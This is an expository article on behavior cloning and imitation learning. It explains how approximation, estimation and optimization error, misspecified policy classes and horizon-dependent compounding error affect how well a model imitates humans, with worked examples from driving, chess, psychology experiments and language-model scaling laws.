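# Compounding error in behavior cloning when the human policy lies outside the model class

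## What is behavior cloning, and what is a model class?

Behavior cloning trains a model to act by having it predict what a demonstrator did next. A person performs a task, a data set records each situation and the action the person took in it, and training adjusts the model until it gives those actions high probability. Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded demonstrations. Dean Pomerleau used it in 1988 to train a neural network that steered a vehicle. Pre-training a language model on human text is the same procedure with words as the actions.

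When the model acts alone, one mistake can lead to the next. An odd steering movement puts the car somewhere the human never drove, and an odd word becomes part of the text that the model has to continue. Researchers call this compounding error, or error amplification. More demonstrations help a great deal if some setting of the model would reproduce the human exactly, but if no such setting exists, some error remains however much data the model is trained on, and it can grow with the length of the task. How fast this error grows and how much of it a better algorithm can remove matter for any plan to have machines imitate people over long tasks, including AI safety proposals that rely on an AI being safe because it behaves as a human would.

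### States, actions and policies

The usual formal model of a task is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s, which describes the current situation, takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). The number of steps in the task, H, is called the horizon. For a driver, the state might be the camera image and the speed, the action a steering angle, and H the number of steering decisions in a trip.

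A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). The human's policy is π⋆. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the list of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step H. Starting states, actions and transitions can all be random, so each policy π has a probability distribution P^π over trajectories. The human's distribution is P⋆. A return is a score for a trajectory, usually the sum of rewards over its steps, and the value J(π) is the average return under π.

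In behavior cloning, the learner never observes the return, and the demonstrator doesn't have to be good at the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows any demonstrator policy, and the learner's aim is only to score about as well as that policy does.

Text generation is a special case, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses it as its running example. The state is the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. The state therefore contains the complete past, unlike a single camera image.

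Demonstrations usually show which action the human chose, but not how likely they were to choose it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts imitation with distillation, in which one network learns from another. At a crossroads, a distilled network receives the teacher's whole distribution, say 80% right and 20% left, while an imitator receives only "turned right". The learner normally can't observe a human demonstrator's probabilities directly, so it has to infer them from many recorded turns.

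### The log-loss

Suppose the data consist of n demonstrated trajectories. Behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss picks, from the policies available to it, the one that minimizes

L(π) = − Σᵢ Σₕ log π(aₕⁱ | sₕⁱ)

where the sums run over the n trajectories and the H steps of each, and aₕⁱ is the action the human took at step h of trajectory i. An action to which the policy gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. An action to which it gave probability 0.01 adds 4.6, using natural logarithms. Put "the text so far" for the state and "the next token" for the action, and L is the next-token prediction objective of language-model pre-training.

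It is also maximum likelihood over whole trajectories. Foster and colleagues show this by writing out the probability of a trajectory under π:

P^π(trajectory) = P₀(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · T(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting probability P₀ and the transitions T belong to the environment and are the same for every policy, so the policy that minimizes L also makes the demonstrated trajectories most probable. If a model gives the three tokens of a demonstrated answer probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, it would write that whole answer by itself with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and its loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02.

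So a loss that scores one step at a time fits the distribution of complete trajectories. But all the states in the sum come from the human, so L doesn't measure how the model acts in situations caused by its own earlier actions.

### The policy class

The model class, or policy class, is the set Π of all policies that the learner can output. For a neural network, Π contains every policy that some setting of the weights produces. The architecture and the inputs determine Π before training begins. The problem is realizable, or well-specified, if the human's policy π⋆ is in Π, and misspecified otherwise.

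According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), the most common approach to imitation has historically been to maximize the likelihood of demonstrated actions over a chosen class of policies. The theoretical guarantees typically assume that this class contains the expert, which is doubtful when the expert is a person. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the assumption strong in practice and unreasonable where human annotators supply the feedback. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that experts often rely on richer representations than the learner has.

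Suppose a human alternates between a left and a right button for ten presses, always starting with left. Every policy in the learner's model class presses left with the same probability p at every step, whatever was pressed before. Each demonstration contains five lefts and five rights, so the loss on n demonstrations is −5n log p − 5n log(1−p). This loss is minimized at p = ½ for every n, so more demonstrations don't change the learned policy. That policy reproduces the human's sequence with probability 1/1024, which is the highest probability any policy in the class can achieve.

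If the learner's policy can depend on the previous press, a single demonstration shows what to press first, what to press after left and what to press after right, so cloning copies the human perfectly. Rohatgi and colleagues mention the same mismatch in robotics, where the demonstrator's choice may depend on the full history while the model responds only to the current state.

### Three kinds of error

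In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of a trained model into three parts. Applied to cloning, they are:

- Approximation error is the gap between the human's policy and the best policy in Π.
- Estimation error is the further loss from choosing a policy on n demonstrations instead of on the human's full distribution.
- Optimization error is the loss from stopping the training algorithm before it reaches the minimum.

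Longer or more careful training lowers the optimization error. More demonstrations lower the estimation error but don't change the approximation error. A larger class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, because more candidate policies can fit the sample by luck. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same split for modern networks in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, where they call estimation error "statistical error". They note that many analyses assume exact minimization, which sets the optimization error to zero.

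The coin-flipping learner's failure is entirely approximation error. It has no optimization error, since its loss has one parameter and an obvious minimum, and no estimation error, because every demonstration is identical.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

We need a measure to define "gap" and "best." Three are standard, and each compares the human's probability distribution, P, with the learner's, Q.

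The total variation between two distributions P and Q is ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

The squared Hellinger distance between distributions P and Q is Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))². Foster and colleagues omit the factor of ½ that some authors put in front, so their squared distance ranges from 0 to 2.

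KL divergence averages a log-ratio and has no upper limit. Forward KL, Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), averages over what the human does, while reverse KL, Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)), averages over what the learner does.

With two possible actions the numbers are easy to check by hand:

| Measure | Human 50/50, learner 90/10 | Human 99/1, learner 100/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.211 | 0.010 |
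| Forward KL | 0.511 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.368 | 0.010 |

In the right-hand column, the learner never takes an action that the human takes 1% of the time. Total variation and Hellinger distance are small in this case, but forward KL is infinite. If the learner instead occasionally takes an action that the human never takes, reverse KL is infinite instead of forward KL.

Total variation and Hellinger distance bound each other, but neither gives an upper bound on KL. The squared Hellinger distance is always at least the square of the total variation and at most twice the total variation. For the left-hand column, this gives 0.16 ≤ 0.211 ≤ 0.80.

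*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that a policy's expected log-loss is exactly the sum of the data's entropy, which is the demonstrator's own unpredictability, and a reducible error, which is the forward KL from demonstrator to model. The entropy is the same for every policy, so with unlimited data and perfect optimization, cloning returns the policy in Π with the smallest forward KL. Another policy in Π may be closer to the human in total variation or Hellinger distance.

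The split also means that a loss value alone doesn't show how good the imitation is. The coin-flipping learner has an expected loss of 10 log 2, about 6.93, per ten-press demonstration. The alternating human is fully predictable, so the entropy is 0 and the entire loss is forward KL. If a different human flips a fair coin before each press, the same learner has the same expected loss, but all of it is entropy and the imitation is perfect.

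The term "irreducible" can mislead because papers use it differently. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses "irreducible loss" for the constant that remains in a fitted curve as models, data and computation grow, and interprets it as an estimate of the entropy of the data. Rohatgi and colleagues use "irreducible error" for the distance from the human policy to the best policy in a fixed class, which a larger class might well reduce. An error that no increase in scale would remove, such as one caused by the model lacking an input that the human had, would be included in the fitted constant and look like randomness in the human's behavior.

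To describe whole tasks, theorists apply these measures to the trajectory distributions P^π and P⋆. Rohatgi and colleagues define misspecification as the smallest squared Hellinger distance between P^π and P⋆ over all π in Π. They avoid KL because it can be infinite even when the Hellinger distance is arbitrarily small. *Learning When to Stop*, which deals with deterministic policies, uses the probability that a policy departs from the expert at any point in the trajectory, taking the larger of the values for the training and deployment environments.

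Foster and colleagues prove a bound for log-loss cloning that has a separate term for each of the three kinds of error. For a finite class, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the human's trajectories is at most the sum of an estimation term, a misspecification term and an optimization term. The estimation term is 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and n is the number of demonstrations. For a million policies and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.105 with 1,000 demonstrations and 0.0105 with 10,000. The misspecification term does not depend on n. It is zero when Π contains the human's policy, and otherwise it depends on a stricter divergence that, like KL, can be infinite.

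### From distance to lost return

A distance between distributions is only interesting if it has consequences for the task. Total variation has a direct one. Take any return that lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the whole trajectory. The most that the learner can lose relative to the human, over all such returns, is exactly the total variation between their trajectory distributions:

max over returns of [J(π⋆) − J(π)] = TV(P⋆, P^π)

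The learner loses the most when the return is 1 for every trajectory that the human produces more often than the learner and 0 for the rest. The human's expected return then exceeds the learner's by the sum of P⋆ − P^π over the trajectories where that difference is positive, which is the total variation. No other return between 0 and 1 gives a larger gap, because lowering the return on those trajectories shrinks the sum, and raising it on the others adds terms that are zero or negative. If the return runs from 0 to R, the largest loss is R times the total variation.

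Rohatgi and colleagues state the equality for settings where the state includes the history, as it does in text, because step-by-step rewards can then add up to any function of the trajectory. If the state does not include the history, rewards that depend only on the current state and action cannot represent every such function. Total variation is then an upper bound on the true loss, which may be smaller.

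Total variation distance measures the worst case over returns, and the gap for a particular return can be much smaller. In the toy example, the distance between the alternating human and the coin-flipping learner is 1 − 1/1024, or about 0.999. The gap in expected return is that large if the return is 1 for the human's exact sequence of ten alternating presses and 0 otherwise. If the return is the share of neighboring presses that differ, the human gets 1 and the learner averages ½. If it is the share of left presses, both average ½. Rohatgi and colleagues grant that distances of this kind may be too pessimistic when the return has a known structure, such as linearity. Without such knowledge, the worst case is the natural standard because the learner must choose its policy before the return is known.

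## Why would a human's policy lie outside the model class?

Many self-driving systems can't read the hand gestures that human drivers understand at an intersection. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury et al., 2025) uses this example to argue that a learner often cannot copy its demonstrator in every situation. The mismatch can come from the learner's inputs, memory, physical body or model size, and the remedy depends on which it is.

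### Missing context

Write x for what the model receives and z for anything else that influenced the human. The human's policy is π⋆(a|x,z), but the model can only produce some π(a|x). With unlimited data, the best it can do is match π̄(a|x), the human's behavior averaged over the hidden z. The expected log-loss of any policy π then has three parts:

loss = H(a|x,z) + I(a;z|x) + KL(π̄ ‖ π)

H(a|x,z) is the entropy that remains in the human's choice given everything that influenced it. I(a;z|x), the conditional mutual information, is how much knowing z would improve the best possible prediction. The KL term is the average forward KL from π̄ to the model. A larger model class can reduce only the KL term, because reducing the mutual information requires giving the model new inputs.

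Suppose a driver brakes exactly when another car honks, which happens in half of the situations that look alike on camera. The horn determines the driver's choice, so the first term is 0. A model that receives only the camera image has no information about the horn, so the second term is log 2, or 0.693. If the class contains only policies that brake at most 20% of the time, the KL term adds at least another 0.223. A more flexible class would remove the 0.223, but the model would need audio to remove the 0.693.

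Hidden context doesn't always prevent imitation. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives two driving examples in which the data contain no sound. In one, a rule over other variables reproduces the driver's decisions perfectly. In the other, every policy based on the two available inputs earns an expected reward of 0.5, while the driver earns 1. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether imitation is feasible, based on a diagram of what causes what. It also shows that imitation can still be feasible when the diagram fails the test, if the learner uses quantitative knowledge of the expert's trajectories.

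The history can also reveal hidden context, which is why *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) trains policies that depend on it. Text is the most favorable case because, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out, any distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the text so far. Suppose half the writers in a data set are British and half are American. An ideal model uses British spelling in half its texts and American spelling in the other half, and it stays consistent within each text because the earlier words indicate which kind of writer it is continuing. Its texts have exactly the same distribution as the human texts, even though it is never given the writer's identity.

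Even a model that matches how often humans take each action can earn a lower return than they do, if the return depends on context that only the humans see. For example, people in a village can read a thermometer before they write down the current temperature. An ideal text model that can't see the thermometer can only write each number as often as they do, so its answer may be wrong.

### Causal confusion

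Adding inputs also carries a risk. For example, the camera image might include a dashboard light that is on whenever the driver is braking. Braking lasts for many frames, so the light in one frame strongly predicts the driver's next action. A model that relies on the light will score well on the demonstrations, but when it drives alone, it has no signal to start braking because the light only comes on once the car is braking.

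*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports failures of this kind in several benchmark control tasks and in realistic driving settings. Models with access to more information could perform worse than models with less.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes causal confusion from missing context. In causal confusion, the learner receives everything the expert observes, but no information about which inputs cause the expert's actions. The human's policy may therefore be in the model class, but training produces a different one because the demonstrations barely distinguish them. A limited class makes this worse. If no policy in the class can detect the pedestrian who made the driver brake, then braking when the brake light is on may be the best fit in the class, however many demonstrations there are.

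### Memory, bodies and size

A model with a short memory loses earlier context. In chess, the current position (with a few details such as castling rights) determines what can happen next, but people also follow plans they formed several moves ago. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) trained a 5-million-parameter network to predict human moves. It predicted 54.0% of moves correctly from the current position alone and 55.4% when it also received the previous seven positions. Extending the history to 31 positions brought no further gain.

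In text, the useful history is much longer. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that the entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its limit as a power of n. The lowest loss a model can reach therefore depends on the length of its context window, and each extension of the window lowers that loss by less than the one before.

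A human's body also differs from a robot's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues mention humanoid robots, whose proportions prevent them from copying human motion exactly, and robot arms that can bring a peg close to a hole but can't insert it as dexterously as a person because they have no sense of touch. Collecting demonstrations by having a person operate the robot remotely doesn't fully solve this, since wear and manufacturing differences make even two robots of the same model move differently. A robot may also be unable to reach some states that the human demonstrated.

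The human's behavior may also be too complex for a model of limited size. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a limited model trained on all the text on the internet, and mention small models that learn from large ones. In these cases the model may have all the inputs it needs, and a bigger network would fit better.

### How scaling laws divide the loss

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and its training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, they fitted

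L(N,D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They derived this form by comparing three predictors: the best possible predictor f\*, the best transformer with N parameters f_N, and the model f̄ that training actually produces. The loss of f̄ is

L(f̄) = L(f\*) + [L(f_N) − L(f\*)] + [L(f̄) − L(f_N)]

The constant 1.69 estimates L(f\*), the entropy of text. The size term estimates the first bracket, the approximation error, which is the forward KL between the human distribution and the best policy in the class. The data term estimates the second bracket, and combines estimation error with the optimization error from making only one pass over the data.

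For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The approximation error, 0.083, is only about 4% of that loss. The constant 1.69 includes both H(a|x,z) and I(a;z|x), since *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* identifies it with the loss of the best possible predictor *given the inputs*.

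*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the fitted formula matched them poorly. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably made fewer than 500. The optimizer had stopped too early, and rounding had biased the published coefficients.

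A more recent law comes from Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study by researchers at Meta. They raise the sum of the size and data terms to a power k:

L(N,D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k = 1 gives the older, additive law. On a grid of models that the team trained, the best fit was k ≈ 0.31. The average error in predicting the loss of much larger runs fell from 5.17% to 0.70%.

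The new law also lowers the estimated floor, E, from 1.75 under the additive law to 1.14 on the same runs. With unlimited data, the published coefficients give a 5-billion-parameter model an approximation error of about 0.25 under the additive law and 0.78 under the new one. Videau and colleagues explain that their data determine the total loss but not how it divides between a constant floor and a slowly decaying term, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off.

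*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) shows the same pattern. Its estimate of E is 1.42 with the additive law and 1.03 with the new law, which also predicted the loss of a held-out model about three times as accurately. The assumed floor also affects the estimated benefit of size. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving the floor out changed the fitted size exponent by nearly a factor of two. So scaling laws show that approximation error exists and shrinks as models get larger, but they don't yet determine how large it is.

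### Predicting human chess moves

The measurement is cleaner in chess because researchers have millions of recorded human decisions and can vary the model's size and inputs separately. The usual score is the share of positions in which the model's top prediction matches the person's move.

Even a perfect imitator wouldn't predict every human choice, because people's choices vary. If people play the most popular move in some position 55% of the time, even a model with exactly the right probabilities will predict that move correctly only 55% of the time. Similarly, a survey respondent might answer the same question differently next week. Low accuracy is therefore not evidence of misspecification by itself. Better evidence comes from enlarging the model while keeping its inputs fixed. If accuracy rises, and data and training aren't the bottleneck, the smaller model class couldn't represent part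 of the human's policy.

Monroe and colleagues trained three sizes of Maia-3, the latest in a line of networks that predict human chess moves. Each model received the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. On 884,049 positions from online blitz games, the models with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters predicted the player's move 55.4%, 56.6% and 57.1% of the time. The previous record was 55.9%, set by a 355-million-parameter model that also used search.

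*Matilda* (2026) compared the two larger models on players of different strengths:

| Player's rating | 23 million parameters | 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 56.8% | 58.0% |

More than tripling the model's size makes almost no difference for weak players and a clear difference for strong ones. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so the remaining error comes mostly from randomness. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to model. If that is right, approximation error is largest for the most skilled humans.

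Extra inputs can improve a model more than extra size. The chess model *Otter* (2026) scored 47.61% when given only the position and 55.23% in its full version, which also uses the game's history and time. Tailoring a model to one person has helped less so far. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) fine-tuned Maia-2, the predecessor of Maia-3, on individual players' games and raised mean accuracy by only 0.5%.

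### Predicting participants in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, holding out 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur's average log-loss on the held-out participants' choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialized cognitive models. A loss of 0.44 means Centaur gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, as a geometric mean.

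Some of the remaining loss must come from missing context. For example, the data don't include a participant's age or personality, and Binz and colleagues want to add such information.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether good predictions make Centaur a good imitator. In one task, a simulated participant chooses repeatedly between two options. The first pays off 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds switch after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the participant's next choice better than Llama did. But when it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted to the switch less well than Llama, and in some runs it never changed its choice. This can happen if a model usually repeats the last choice, because it will then predict almost every trial correctly except the switch.

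The two teams also disagree about a task that tests how people trade exploration against reward. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play it alone and found an average score of 54.12, close to the human average of 52.78. Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices change with the number of trials left, and found that Centaur didn't reproduce the human pattern.

Despite these failures, some version of the network might still be able to imitate the participants. Fine-tuning froze Llama's own weights and trained only added parameters, which were 0.15% as numerous as the original ones. The model class was therefore much narrower than the set of all policies that a 70-billion-parameter network can represent.

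### Are large networks flexible enough?

One objection is that modern networks can represent almost anything, so the mismatch is negligible in practice. Some of Centaur's critics accept that premise. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced them. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. However, that result concerns one trained model, and the same network might have predicted the agent well after training on the agent's choices.

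The chess results for weak players and the scaling laws, in which the size term tends to zero as N grows, both support the flexibility view. But strong players' moves still become more predictable with larger models, and the size term is not negligible at the sizes researchers have measured. Forward KL also adds up over a text. At 0.083 per token, the figure from the 2022 fit, it reaches 83 over 1,000 tokens, which is far too large to guarantee that total variation is small.

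A more flexible model class helps most where the model receives the whole history and the return depends only on that history, as with some kinds of text. It can't help a car or robot whose sensors omit something the human relied on, because I(a;z|x) is the same for every model class.

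## How do small imitation errors grow over a long task?

A learner that disagrees with the human at 1% of steps might lose 1% of the return or most of it, depending on what happens after a mistake. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a racing game in which a linear model learned to steer from screenshots and a person's steering angles. The model predicted the steering about as well on held-out data as on its training data. But when it drove, its errors compounded and it failed three or four times per lap. No amount of extra training data fixed this.

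### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper bound on the reward lost to imitation errors. Suppose the human is deterministic and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the human in the state the human reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the H steps. Held-out demonstrations are enough to estimate ε because it measures errors only in states the human reaches.

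Suppose the learner and the human start in the same state, and the environment responds to them in the same way as long as they take the same actions.

1. Until the learner's first mistake, both pass through the same states.
2. The first mistake therefore falls at step t with probability at most εₜ.
3. After that mistake, the learner may be in states it never trained on, so ε gives no information about its accuracy. At worst, it earns 0 on each of the H − t + 1 steps from t onward while the human earns 1.

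Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives

J(π⋆) − J(π) ≤ Σₜ (H − t + 1) εₜ ≤ H Σₜ εₜ = H²ε

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has H = 100 steps and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.01 at each one. If it corrects each mistake immediately, the expected number of bad steps is Hε = 1.

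If the first mistake is permanent, every later step is bad too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the expected number of bad steps in this case as

Hε + (H−1)ε(1−ε) + (H−2)ε(1−ε)² + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1)

Each term is the probability that the first mistake happens at a given step times the number of steps that mistake spoils. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 37. The learner has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, and a run with a mistake has about 59 bad steps on average.

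| Steps, H | Error rate, ε | Bad steps if undone at once | Bad steps if permanent | Upper bound (H²ε or H, whichever is smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 2 | 114 | 200 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 4 |

When mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the task quadruples the average number of bad steps that permanent mistakes cause. When mistakes are common, this number grows more slowly, because most runs already contain a mistake and no run can have more than H bad steps.

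Mistakes don't have to be permanent for the cost to grow quadratically. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. The expected number of mistakes is

H/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + ½

This would be the result if a slip made every later output wrong until a second slip reversed it. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, it is about 29.

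In many real tasks, mistakes do less damage. Bagnell suggests reading H as an effective horizon, or how long one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions. If the learner in the worked example needed five steps to return to the human's path, it would have at most about five bad steps in 100.

### How much data does it take?

The quadratic bound takes ε as given, so it doesn't show how well a policy cloned from n demonstrations will perform. Ross and Bagnell give an example in which a learner with error rate ε loses on the order of H²ε. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning loses nothing in that example after a single demonstration. The example shows that a given ε can lead to a large loss, but not that cloning would produce such an ε.

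They therefore looked for the best that any learner can do in a tabular task, which has a finite set of states, S, and a separate choice of action for every state at every step. If the human is deterministic, cloning copies the human's action in every state that the demonstrations reached at that step, so it can err only in the other states. If the human reaches a state at that step with probability p, the chance that the state is missing from n demonstrations and then comes up in a new run is p(1−p)ⁿ, which is less than 1/n. Summing over states gives ε ≤ |S|/n, so by the quadratic bound the loss is at most |S|H²/n.

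No learner can do better than this in general, apart from a constant factor. For every learner, there is a task and a deterministic human for which the loss is of order |S|H²/n. The learner has no information about what the human would do, or where each action leads, in states it has never visited, and in the worst tasks a wrong guess adds loss for the rest of the run. The lower bound holds even if the learner can act in the environment for n episodes and query the human for the right action along the way, although these queries help when the human could recover from the learner's mistakes.

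Knowing the environment's transition probabilities also helps. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the human in the states covered by half of the demonstrations. Elsewhere, it chooses actions so that how often it visits each state and takes each action there matches the other half. Its loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/n, an improvement by a factor of 10 when H = 100. Their lower bound for this setting is |S|H/n, so they left open whether a better algorithm exists.

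In these tabular tasks, the learner can represent every possible policy, including the human's. Quadratic growth can therefore occur without any misspecification.

### A bound without the horizon

Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic growth disappears for many other policy classes. They measure the error over whole trajectories instead of single steps. If the human's policy is in the class and training finds the minimum of the log-loss, only the estimation term of their three-part bound remains. For this case they give it with a smaller constant, so that with probability at least 1 − δ,

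D²(P⋆, P^π) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance. For a deterministic human, they also prove that

J(π⋆) − J(π) ≤ 4R · D²(P⋆, P^π)

where the return lies between 0 and R. Neither formula contains H. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the squared distance is at most 0.034 and the lost return at most 0.13R. This holds for a task of 100 steps or 10,000, provided that the class and R stay the same.

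The older analysis gives a bound of order RH log(|Π|/δ)/n. Without the constant factor, the bound is 1.7R for the 100-step task, which is more than the learner could lose.

### Why the horizon drops out

The proof uses the probability ρ that two policies choose different actions at one or more steps of a run. For ρ(π⋆‖π), the human acts, and we also sample an action from the learner's policy in each state the human reaches. For ρ(π‖π⋆), the learner acts, and we sample the human's policy only for comparison.

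The lost return is at most R · ρ(π⋆‖π), because the learner can lose at most R if it disagrees with the human at least once, and otherwise it produces the same trajectory and earns the same return.

The symmetry step shows that ρ(π⋆‖π) = ρ(π‖π⋆). The probability of agreeing at every step is

1 − ρ = Σ P₀(s₁) · ∏ₕ π⋆(aₕ|sₕ) · π(aₕ|sₕ) · T(sₕ₊₁|sₕ,aₕ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories and the last step has no transition factor. Swapping π⋆ and π doesn't change the product. It makes no difference whose action moves the environment either, because both policies chose the same one. So the learner's chance of getting through its own run without departing from the human equals its chance of matching a human run from start to finish.

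A learner's per-step error rate can differ between the human's states and its own. In the worked example with permanent mistakes, the learner goes wrong at 1% of steps on the human's states and 37% on its own.

The last part of the proof bounds ρ using the squared Hellinger distance, D². For a given human trajectory, let q be the probability that the learner would choose all H of the human's actions. If the human is deterministic, ρ is the average of 1 − q, and D² is the average of 2(1 − √q). Since 2(1 − √q) is never smaller than 1 − q, ρ ≤ D² in this case. Foster and colleagues use a more general inequality that gives ρ ≤ 4D², which is the source of the 4 in their theorem.

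The older analysis is wasteful because it combines two bounds that can't both be tight for the same learner. It first uses the data to bound the per-step error rate ε, which is tight when mistakes cluster in a few rare runs. It then converts ε into a bound on lost return, which is tight when mistakes are spread out. These two cases can have the same ε but very different values of ρ. With an error rate of 1% per step over 100 steps, ρ is 0.63 if the mistakes are spread evenly, but 0.01 if the learner gets every step wrong in one run out of 100 and is perfect in the others.

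Mistakes that are spread out over a task are easy to detect from complete demonstrations. Suppose every policy in the class is deterministic and cloning returns one that matches all n demonstrations. A policy that disagrees with each demonstration with probability ρ matches all n with probability (1−ρ)ⁿ. For ρ = 0.63, it has almost no chance of matching even ten. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 95% chance that every policy that matches them all has ρ below 0.017.

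### Sharing parameters across steps

The horizon can still matter because log|Π| can depend on it. Consider a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 100 steps. If the learner must use the same rule at every step, there are 2¹⁰ deterministic policies, and log|Π| is about 7. If it can use a different rule at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, and log|Π| is about 693. In the second case, data from step 5 doesn't help the learner choose actions at step 6.

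The reward scale matters too. R might be 1 however long the task is, as when a model gets one point for a correct final answer. If each step can earn a point, R = H. For a deterministic human in the class, Foster and colleagues get the following rates, where Π₁ is the set of rules available at a single step:

| | Parameters shared across steps | Separate parameters at each step |
|---|---|---|
| R fixed | log\|Π\|/n | H log\|Π₁\|/n |
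| R = H | H log\|Π\|/n | H² log\|Π₁\|/n |

The quadratic growth in the bottom right cell agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues' tabular result. Most practical systems are in the left column. A transformer, for example, uses the same weights at every position in a text.

When each step is worth one point, linear growth in the number of steps H is the best possible in general, even for a class of two policies. Foster and colleagues prove this with a two-state task in which every run stays in the state where it starts. One state is so rare that n demonstrations will probably all miss it. A learner that starts there must guess which of two actions the human would take, and it loses all H points if it guesses wrong. The expected loss is of order H/n, even if the learner can query the human during its own runs.

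### Humans who vary their choices

The guarantee is weaker for a human whose choices vary. Suppose a human presses left 51% of the time, the learner does so 50% of the time, and the return is R for left and 0 for right. The learner loses 0.01R, but the squared Hellinger distance, D², is only about 0.0001. The lost return is proportional to D, so the bound 4R · D² fails.

When the human acts randomly, the bound on the loss shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n, so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce it by a factor of about 10, compared with 100 for a deterministic human. The leading term in Foster and colleagues' bound is √(6σ²D²), where σ² measures how much the human's own random choices make the return vary. Since σ² is zero for a deterministic human and never more than R², the bound still doesn't depend on H when R and the model class are fixed.

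If each of the H steps can earn a point, keeping the loss below a fixed number of points can take on the order of H² demonstrations, even with parameters shared across steps. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general, even if it can query the human. The number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed fraction of the H available points doesn't grow with H.

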